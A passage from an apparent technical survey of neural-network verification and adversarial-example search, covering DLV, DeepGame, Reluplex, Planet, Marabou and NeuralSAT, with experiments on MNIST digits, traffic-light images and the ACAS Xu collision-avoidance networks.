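θ is the size of JSMA's change to a pixel. The L1 distances are smaller than the L2 distances, which is impossible under the usual definitions. The figures make sense if they are averages per pixel, in which case the ordinary distances for a 784-pixel digit are 784 times the L1 figures and 28 times the L2 figures.

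Among the settings with success rates of 97% or more, JSMA made the smallest changes, followed by DLV and then FGSM. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per digit. JSMA took about ten minutes but tried ten target classes in that time, so Huang and colleagues consider DLV and JSMA similar in speed.

DLV's slower multi-path search could find smaller changes than JSMA. On one image of a 7, both methods worked directly on the pixels and got the image classified as a "3". JSMA's changed image had an L1 distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of 0.17 from the original, compared with 0.02 and 0.14 for DLV's. These distances are equivalent to completely changing roughly 23 pixels for JSMA and 15 for DLV.

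The table also shows that a failed search is weak evidence of robustness. With a limit of 150 neurons, DLV found no adversarial example for 21% of the digits. JSMA succeeded on 99%, so at least 20% of the digits, nearly all of those on which DLV failed, had an adversarial example that DLV did not find. This doesn't contradict DLV's results, because JSMA's images may lie outside the region that DLV searched.

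Huang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the network on the adversarial examples, but they report no such experiment. We therefore can't tell from their results whether retraining would remove the failures DLV found, let alone prevent others.

### What a safe verdict covers

Huang and colleagues state that DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists for the given region and manipulations. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) also calls the method sound and complete. The theorems support these claims only if the manipulations are minimal, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical.

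Even with minimal steps, the verdicts on digits would not establish local robustness at a stated distance, because the search started in a hidden layer without a limit on how far the pixels could move. When DLV reports a digit safe for 40 neurons, the verdict covers a box in which those 40 activations vary by up to 1 and the other 21,592 stay fixed. A heuristic picked the 40 neurons, and an adversarial change that involves any other neuron lies outside the box.

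Checking "the entire network" also has a narrow meaning. DLV follows each selected neuron to only one neuron in the next layer, so it reaches every layer but only a few neurons in each.

Inside the box, DLV considers only three values for each neuron and searches the neurons in groups of five, assuming that the groups are independent. We can use the settings to roughly estimate how much of the starting layer this search covers.

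| Reported safe | Neurons that may change | Combinations when searched in groups | All combinations of the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the plane | 2 inputs | 9 | 9 |
| MNIST digit | 40 | 1,944 | about 10¹⁹ |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 125 | 6,075 | about 4 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Street sign (VGG16) | 20,000 | 972,000 | about 10⁹⁵⁴² |

For the point in the plane, the search was exhaustive, but its steps were too long to find the other class in the surrounding square. For the three images, the search could miss an adversarial example that lies between the steps or one that requires changes in several groups it never combined. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second street sign needs more complex manipulations, involving more neurons, before its class changes. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the single path had missed a suitable combination of changes to the same 20,000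 neurons.

Refinement in deeper layers was meant to catch what long steps miss. But DLV checks this refinement only up to the precision ε, which was 1 for all the image networks. A step of length 1 in a deeper layer can skip over a small region of another class, just as a step in the first layer can.

### Discrete pixels, continuous activations

Huang and colleagues defend using steps by pointing out that digital images are discrete, so refinement has a natural end. They also question the benefit of searching continuous spaces directly, as Reluplex does.

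They have a point about the input layer, since a search in steps of one grey level would miss nothing. But DLV's experiments on images did not use steps that small. In the comparison that ran DLV on the pixels of an image of a 7, one manipulation could change a pixel by 1.0, the whole range from black to white.

The argument is weaker still in a hidden layer. Suppose a neuron gives a pixel a weight of 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. One grey level then moves the neuron by 0.5/255, or about 0.002. Even a change from black to white moves it by only 0.5, so a step of 1 requires changes to other pixels. A huge number of real images have activations within that one step. These activations are finite in number because the images are, but they do not line up with DLV's grid.

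The grid also contains many points that no image can produce, because the 21,632 activations in the first hidden layer all depend on the same 784 pixels. When Z3 finds no image for a grid point, DLV discards the point. This is reasonable, but real images with activations near that point then go unchecked. Huang and colleagues do not report how many points DLV discarded.

### Searching without access to the network

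*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presented the group's next method, a tool called SafeCV that needs only the network's outputs, not its weights or hidden-layer activations. It uses SIFT, an older computer vision technique, to find distinctive spots in the picture, and assigns each pixel a probability based on the size and strength of the spots around it. In a two-player game, one player picks a spot, and the other picks a pixel near it and sets that pixel to its highest or lowest value. Monte Carlo tree search looks for the sequence of moves that changes the picture's predicted class with the smallest change to the picture.

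Wicker and colleagues tried this on the winning network from a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Changing an average of 4.85 of a photograph's 37,632 input values changed its class, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per photograph. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. The researchers then took the 500 photographs that the network had not already classified as green and got it to classify every one as green, changing 3.23 values on average.

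The DLV paper also proposes that a search in steps would amount to a proof if each step were at most 2ℓ/ħ. Here ħ is a Lipschitz constant for the network's confidence in a class, and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence in the original class between any two inputs with different classes.

The problem is that ℓ is 0 over all real-valued inputs, which makes the permitted step 0 too. This is because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and their confidences then differ by arbitrarily little. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which gives a positive number but no guarantee for other inputs.

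### Covering the gaps with a Lipschitz bound

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) replaced ℓ with the winning class's lead over the second-highest class, which a program can calculate at each grid point. This is the basis of DeepGame. The two players can combine changes from different features, so the method does not need DLV's assumption that features are independent.

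Take a grid with spacing τ over images with n input values. Under L2, the diagonal of a grid cell is d = τ√n, and every input in the region is within d/2 of some grid point. Let g be the winner's lead at that point, and let ħ_w and ħ_c be the Lipschitz constants for the winner w and a rival c. Over a distance of d/2, the winner's confidence can fall by at most ħ_w·d/2 and the rival's can rise by at most ħ_c·d/2. The rival therefore cannot overtake if

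(ħ_w + ħ_c) · d/2 ≤ g

If this holds for every rival at every grid point in the region, checking the grid points is enough. This condition gives the guarantee that minimal manipulations were supposed to provide, in a form that can be tested.

It also requires a very fine grid. If the lead is 0.9 and the two constants add up to 10 (both made-up figures), d can be at most 0.18. For a digit with 784 pixels, τ can then be at most 0.18/28, or about 0.0064, which is less than two grey levels. This makes the search almost as fine as the unit steps that Huang and colleagues called impractical.

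The condition also fails near a class boundary. If two neighbouring grid points had different classes, the point halfway between them would be less than half a diagonal from both, so each class would have to score higher than the other there, which is impossible. The condition can therefore hold only in regions where all the grid points have the same class, so it can prove that a radius is safe but cannot hold in a region that includes an adversarial grid point.

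DeepGame computes its lower bound on the smallest adversarial distance with A*, a search algorithm that tries the most promising grid points first. A* ranks each point by its distance from the original input plus the further distance that the Lipschitz constants guarantee to be safe.

For one handwritten 4, the closest adversarial example Wu and colleagues found was at an L2 distance of 2.84, while the radius they proved safe was 0.012. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that radius allows nine pixels to change by one grey level each, or one pixel to change by three. The distance to the nearest adversarial example could be anywhere between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200. The proof also depends on the Lipschitz constants, which DeepGame takes as given, being large enough.

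More computing time narrows the gap, but slowly. Wu and colleagues show that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of input values. An A* iteration took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. When they kept the number of iterations fixed and let the search change more image features, from two up to ten, the bounds moved further apart.

To compare DeepGame with other attacks, Wu and colleagues switched to a version of A* that finds adversarial examples faster but no longer provides a lower bound. They ran six tools on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a limit of ten minutes, and counted only images the network had classified correctly. CW, the Carlini–Wagner attack, treats the search as an optimisation problem, and L0-TRE is another tool from the group behind DeepGame.

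| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DLV was by far the slowest, but it changed fewer pixels than JSMA. In the earlier comparison, JSMA had made the smaller changes. The settings explain at least part of this reversal, because DLV now used its multi-path search and could aim for any wrong class, while JSMA had to reach every wrong class in turn, including the difficult ones.

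## Reluplex: proving rules for a collision-avoidance network

Reluplex checks whole regions of continuous inputs, so an UNSAT result covers every point in the region. DLV and DeepGame check points on a grid, so both need a further argument about the inputs in between. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, and new tools such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still build on it.

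### Two variables for every ReLU

The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" and "simplex". Simplex is a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It keeps a value for every variable and corrects these values step by step until they satisfy all the constraints.

Each equation has one variable alone on the left, and the variables on the right determine its value. An update changes a right-hand variable and recalculates every left-hand variable that depends on it. Simplex cannot change a left-hand variable directly. If one is out of bounds, simplex first swaps it with a variable on the right of its equation (a pivot) and then updates it. Each correction can push another variable out of bounds, which later steps then correct. Once every variable is within its bounds, simplex returns SAT. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds and no variable on the right of its equation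 has room within its own bounds to move in a direction that would help, simplex returns UNSAT.

A ReLU cannot be written as a linear equation, so Katz and colleagues represent it with two variables. The variable b is the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and f is the value passed to the next layer, so f must equal max(0, b). Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds, and Reluplex also lets b and f temporarily violate this equation.

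The solver first uses simplex steps to bring all variables within their bounds. It then picks a pair where f is not max(0, b) and repairs it, either by setting b to the value of f or by setting f to max(0, b). If both variables are on left-hand sides, it must pivot first. The repair may break some bounds, so the solver returns to the simplex steps. It returns SAT when all bounds and all pairs are satisfied at the same time.

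Some pairs of ReLU variables keep breaking after they are repaired, so the solver counts the repairs to each pair. When the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment, it splits the problem into that ReLU's two cases. With the plain two-case encoding, a solver has to choose a state for one ReLU after another. Reluplex postpones these choices and never has to make many of them.

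### The two-neuron example, move by move

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. (The paper describes the output as always equal to the input. Its equations actually give the absolute value of the input, which is the same thing between 0 and 1.)

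The solver writes the network as three equations with helper variables:

a₁ = −x + b₁

a₂ = x + b₂

a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y

The helper variables must equal 0, so b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Every variable starts at 0.

| Move | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
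| Swap a₃ with f₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b₁ and f₁ disagree |
| Raise b₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| Swap a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| Swap a₂ with b₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

After the second move, every variable is within its bounds, and ordinary simplex would stop there. But these values could not come from a real run of the network, because a ReLU that receives 0 cannot output 0.5. Repairing this pair requires two more corrections, which carry the change back to the input. In the last row the second pair is also correct, since max(0, −0.5) = 0. The solver returns SAT with x = 0.5 without having to split.

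### Tightening bounds and splitting

If x ranges from −1 to 1, y cannot lie between 1.5 and 2, because the absolute value of x is at most 1.

The bounds on x limit b₁ and b₂ to between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs at most 1 and y is at most 2. This does not rule out y ≥ 1.5, so the solver has to split on the first ReLU. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so −x is at most 0 and the second ReLU outputs 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1. If the first ReLU is inactive, it outputs 0, and y is the output of the second ReLU alone, which is again at most 1. Both branches contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT. One split was enough because the state of the first ReLU determined that of the second.

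Much of Reluplex's speed comes from tightening the bounds on variables, which can fix a ReLU's state without a split. In the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds fixed the states of all the others. Most simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because it takes extra computation. Reluplex tightens them for one variable after every pivot, and for all the equations every few thousand pivots.

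When bounds contradict each other, the solver can often undo more than the latest split. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the first five. It can then drop the last three and return directly to the fifth. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

### Soundness, completeness and rounding

Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete. For soundness, they show that no step loses a solution. Pivots only rearrange the equations, and tighter bounds follow from the old ones. A split keeps every solution in at least one branch, since b is always at least 0 or at most 0. If a counterexample existed, some branch would contain it, so the solver could not find every branch UNSAT. SAT answers are also correct, because the solver returns SAT only when its current values satisfy every equation, bound and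 pair.

Proving completeness requires only one order of steps that always finishes. Splitting on every ReLU at the start leaves a finite number of purely linear problems, and simplex can solve each one with a suitable pivot rule. This would be hopeless with 300 ReLUs. But splitting a ReLU only after five repairs also guarantees that the solver finishes, because it limits how often the solver can repair a pair before fixing its state.

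These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the program uses ordinary floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. A large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions would make each one at least ten times slower. To limit the errors, the program puts its current values into the original equations every 5,000 pivots and measures how far off they are. If the total error exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds its equations from the originals. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

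Floating-point rounding can make verifiers in general give wrong answers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradict the robustness claims of a complete verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an extreme example of a network with just two weights, both tiny. Because of rounding, another group's certifier, which uses Lipschitz constants, calculated that the network's scores never change, even though the predicted class changes when the input crosses 0.

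Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut that can make UNSAT answers wrong even with exact arithmetic. Suppose the lower bound on b is −0.0001. If the solver raises it to 0, the ReLU is always active and needs no split. This is an under-approximation, because the search now leaves out allowed values between −0.0001 and 0. Any counterexample the solver finds is still real, but if it finds none, one may exist among the omitted values.

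### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argue that finding a network input that satisfies a set of linear constraints is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

To show that it is hard, they translate a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to make at least one entry in every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The translation has three parts:

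- "Not p" becomes 1 − p.
- A clause with entries p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if any entry is 1 and 0 if all three are 0.
- The output adds up the n clauses, and the query is whether it can equal n.

The answer is SAT exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. A method that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

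The catch is that network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to exclude everything between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add two ReLUs per input that are meant to allow only values very close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this part fails and lets every value between 0 and 1 through. The consequence is easy to see with two contradictory clauses, "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p". No truth value satisfies both, but p = 0.5 gives 1 for each, so the query is SAT. Sälzer and Lange fix the construction with the condition

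ReLU(½ − p) + ReLU(p − ½) − ½ = 0

which holds only for p = 0 and p = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also fill a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues propose guessing an input and running the network on it. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues do not show that an input with short numbers always suffices. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, which leaves only a linear program to solve. It follows that if any suitable input exists, so does one with reasonably short numbers.

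The problem stays hard even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and 0. But the problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

### Networks that advise aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table that takes more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft equipment. Its developers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and these need less than 3 MB in total.

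Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 8 layers, including the input and output layers, and 300 ReLUs.

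Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but trial runs cannot prove a rule.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries about whether some output could reach a given value. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none within the four-hour limit per query, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each, but ran out of time whenever it had to split a query into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, most in under ten seconds.

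### Ten rules for the networks

The main experiment checked ten rules. Each reported time is the total for all networks with a given result, and the paper gives no times for runs that timed out.

| Rule | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network | 8 minutes |
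| | counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4. The same if it is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly | proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and comes from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 50 hours |
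| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timeout for 1 | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | counterexample for 1 | 11 hours |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (different network from rule 6) | proved for 1 | 5.5 hours |

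Reluplex proved 130 of 171 combinations of rule and network, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. For rule 1, it needed about 37,000 splits per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states. For every rule, the deepest nesting of splits averaged at most 69 levels.

The counterexample to rule 8 was an input on which the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so Reluplex confirmed a known failure. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network. Running the same query on the new weights would show whether the retraining had worked for the whole region, not just for the counterexample.

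The 35 counterexamples to rule 2 were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided this was acceptable. Retraining on these counterexamples would have taught the networks to follow a rule they did not need. People have to decide whether the network or the rule is wrong, because a solver can only show that the network breaks the rule.

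The short descriptions of the rules also sound broader than their formulas. Rule 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. Rule 6 allows distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, but the two aircraft must be flying within 0.3 degrees of opposite directions. Rule 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it. Katz and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the region.

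### Robustness at a point and over a region

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the 45 networks. They checked five arbitrary inputs, each at five L∞ distances from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Input | Proved robust up to | Counterexample from | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 0.1 | none found | 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 47 minutes |
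| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 5.7 hours |

That makes 19 proofs and 6 counterexamples. For inputs 1 and 4, the smallest distance at which the advice changes lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and more queries in that range could narrow it down. Proofs took much longer at larger distances. For input 5, the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to four hours at 0.1. Inputs 2, 3 and 5 were robust at twice the distance at which inputs 1 and 4 failed, so we can infer little about the rest of the network from a handful of points.

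To cover all inputs at once, Katz and colleagues define global robustness. They place two copies of the network side by side in one formula, give them separate inputs x₁ and x₂, and require for every output that

if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, then |N(x₁) − N(x₂)| ≤ t

where N is the score and t is the largest change allowed. The rule limits changes in the scores because a ban on any change of class would fail at every class boundary, where inputs of different classes can be arbitrarily close together.

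Bollig describes a version that uses classes but applies to a chosen set of inputs, such as the training images. Every input in the set must keep its class under small changes. For a finite set, this is local robustness at each input.

Checking global robustness requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600. The search also takes longer because it is no longer confined to a small neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

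### Rules that linear formulas can and cannot express

The experiments cover linear rules over a region of inputs, local robustness at one point, and robustness over a whole region. Bollig adds properties that compare two runs. A fairness rule for a network that decides on loans could require the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. An equivalence rule could require a small network to choose the same class as a large one for every input in a set, so that the small network could safely replace the large one. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every property of ReLU networks that consists of linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers.

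This list lacks the most important property of an image classifier, which is that it labels a picture "dog" when a person would see a dog. But as Bollig points out, it is extremely hard to write down which pictures show dogs, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) makes the same point about telling a 2 from a 7.

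The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so a rule can state directly what the network should do. For example, an engineer can write "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" as a formula without changing its meaning. For rules about images, someone has to choose a stand-in for human judgement, such as a small distance between two images.

Ehlers used a solver called Planet to check whether changing the pixels of a handwritten 3 could make a network read it as a 4. The pixels at the edge of the image stayed fixed. When every other pixel could change by up to 8% of the range from black to white, Planet proved in less than two minutes that no such change would cause the misreading. When the limit was 12%, it found no answer in four hours.

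The second choice imitated stains on scanned paper. Pixels could change by any amount, but the changes to neighbouring pixels could differ by at most 5% of the range. This allows broad, soft patches that darken the middle of the image by about half the range, and rules out sharp specks. Planet proved in nine minutes that no such patch would make the network read the 3 as a 4. Limiting the difference between neighbouring changes describes realistic dirt much better than limiting each pixel, and it is still a set of linear inequalities. Neither proof rules out the network misreading the 3 as a digit other than 4.

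Ehlers also used Planet to search for an image that the network would classify as a 2 by a wide margin. Planet found one with a lead of 20 over every other digit in under five minutes and one with a lead of 30 in about half an hour. The second contained sharp noise. The query required only that the network score the image as a 2, so the image did not have to look like a 2 to a person.

Even for physical inputs, the ten rules cover only the advice given at a single moment, while a collision depends on how both aircraft move over the following seconds. Katz and colleagues suggest combining Reluplex with earlier work that identified safe regions for a related table-based system. This could show whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice avoid each other.

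### Planet: a SAT solver with a linear relaxation

Planet appeared in the same year as Reluplex and searches differently. Its SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, chooses states for the ReLUs one at a time. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program to check whether the choices so far could still lead to a solution.

At that stage most ReLUs have no fixed state, so Planet replaces each of them with a linear relaxation, a set of inequalities that contains every correct pair of values and some incorrect ones. If the sum b that enters a ReLU lies between a lower limit l below 0 and an upper limit u above 0, the inequalities for its output f are:

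f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, and f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

On a graph, the looser constraints form a triangle whose two lower sides are the bent line of the ReLU. If the linear program has no solution under these constraints, the real network has none either.

The triangles help with the earlier query, where x is from −1 to 1 and y is at least 1.5. They give f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. These upper bounds add up to 1, so y is at most 1 and the query is UNSAT without any split. Separate bounds on the two ReLUs gave only y ≤ 2.

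When the linear program has no solution, Planet looks for a small group of choices that is enough to cause the contradiction and adds a clause that forbids this combination for the rest of the search. Reluplex also uses conflicts to rule out combinations of splits, according to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017). *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Planet's relaxation as tighter than Reluplex's, but notes that Planet has no heuristic for finding a counterexample early. Reluplex can stop as soon as its repairs happen to produce one, as they did in the two-neuron example.

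Planet also supports max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image networks. Reluplex did not handle these directly.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 robustness queries for a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the plain formulas. When Ehlers added Planet's linear inequalities to the formulas, both became much faster, and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most queries. These inequalities therefore seem to have contributed more to the speed than Planet's search did.

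## How later solvers cut the search: Marabou, NeuralSAT and PICID

A solver that splits on ReLUs can reach the same contradiction many times, in branches that differ only in unrelated choices. Planet reduced this repetition by forbidding combinations of ReLU states that had already failed. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, has been standard in SAT solvers since the 1990s, but neural network verifiers were slow to adopt it. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did without it for years. NeuralSAT made it central to its search, and PICID derives its clauses from proofs that Marabou produces.

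### From a contradiction to a clause

Take a network with four inputs, where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and the other three lie between −1 and 1. It has four ReLUs in its first layer:

P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), Q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), R = ReLU(x₃), S = ReLU(x₄)

P, Q, R and S can each be active or inactive, which makes 16 combinations. Suppose the solver makes P inactive, then R and S active, and finally Q inactive. An inactive P means x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and an inactive Q means x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 2x₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ is at least 0.5, so this branch contains no inputs.

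The solver could record that this exact combination of four states is impossible. That would be true but nearly useless, since it will never try the same combination again anyway. R and S played no part in the contradiction, so the solver can leave them out and record a much stronger clause:

P is active or Q is active

This rules out four of the 16 combinations and lets the solver go straight back to its choice about P, dropping the choices about R and S. With P inactive, the clause forces Q to be active, so the solver doesn't need to split on Q. Without the clause, it could hit the same contradiction again for each of the other three combinations of R and S.

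In a network with n ReLUs, a clause about c of them rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ combinations of active and inactive states. Shorter clauses rule out more combinations, so much of the work is finding the few choices that caused a contradiction.

### Marabou

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou's first version as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex, with its own linear programming engine and only limited reasoning about the network's structure. Marabou has since become a general platform, and several of the systems below build on it.

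Marabou simplifies splits by adding a variable a = f − b for each ReLU that receives b and outputs f. This variable is never negative. An active ReLU has a = 0 and an inactive one has f = 0, so a split only tightens the bounds of existing variables and adds no equations. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that this makes the solver faster in practice. They also ran Marabou on a network with max-pooling and leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative input instead of 0.

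Marabou handles such functions by combining splits with relaxation, which Planet also uses (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*).

Marabou can also divide a hard query into parts and solve them in parallel, which is called split-and-conquer. Processors take parts from a shared queue as they become free. The query is SAT if any part has a counterexample and UNSAT if none does. Marabou can create the parts by dividing the input region. This works well for the collision-avoidance networks, where halving the range of each of the five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, but halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel digit image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, far too many to check.

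### NeuralSAT

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, which uses DPLL(T), the standard design for general-purpose SMT solvers. A SAT solver chooses a state for each ReLU, represented by a variable that is true for active and false for inactive, subject to all the clauses recorded so far. A theory solver then checks whether any real input produces those states and violates the property.

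The theory solver first runs a linear program that includes only the ReLUs with a chosen state. If that program has a solution, the solver quickly computes over-approximated bounds for every neuron by enclosing each undecided ReLU between straight lines and passing the resulting limits through the network. These bounds may show that the output cannot violate the property, which ends the branch. They may also fix the states of further ReLUs, and NeuralSAT passes all of these back to the SAT solver. This exhaustive checking added only about 4% to the running time on average, although experience with general SMT solvers had suggested it would take too long.

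The paper's own example has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

u = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = v − u − 1

The property is that y never exceeds 0, so the query asks for y > 0. NeuralSAT proceeds as follows:

1. Since v is at most 2 and u is at least 0, y is at most 1. This does not settle the query, so NeuralSAT splits on v.
2. If v is inactive, y is at most −1, which contradicts y > 0. NeuralSAT records the clause "v is active".
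3. With v active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so x₂ is at least 0 and the sum that enters u is at least 0.5. The bounds have fixed u as active without a split. They still allow y to be as high as 0.5.
4. Both states are now fixed, so y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. The linear program has no solution. No choice remains that NeuralSAT could undo, so the answer is UNSAT.

On harder problems, an unlucky early split can trap the search in an unproductive part of the tree. NeuralSAT therefore restarts after 300 branches or 50 seconds, up to three times in the experiments. It discards its splitting choices but keeps its clauses, which hold for the whole query regardless of the order in which it splits the ReLUs. It also runs two falsifiers before the search begins, in case a counterexample is easy to find.

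### What the comparison measures

Duong and colleagues compared NeuralSAT with Marabou and three other leading tools, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum. These three combine splits with fast bounds but record no clauses. α,β-CROWN had won the verification competitions of 2021 and 2022. The table shows how many properties each tool proved. A dash means the tool did not work on that set.

| Problems | ReLUs per network | Known to hold | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | MN-BaB | nnenum | Marabou (2021 version) |
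|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 300 | 139 | 139 | 137 | 105 | 139 | 138 |
| MNIST digits | 500–1,500 | 56 | 56 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 35 |
| CIFAR photographs | 17,000–62,000 | 149 | 148 | 144 | 145 | 50 | – |
| CIFAR, residual networks | 11,000 | 49 | 49 | 38 | 34 | – | – |
| CIFAR, hard problems | 9,000–49,000 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 47 | – | – |
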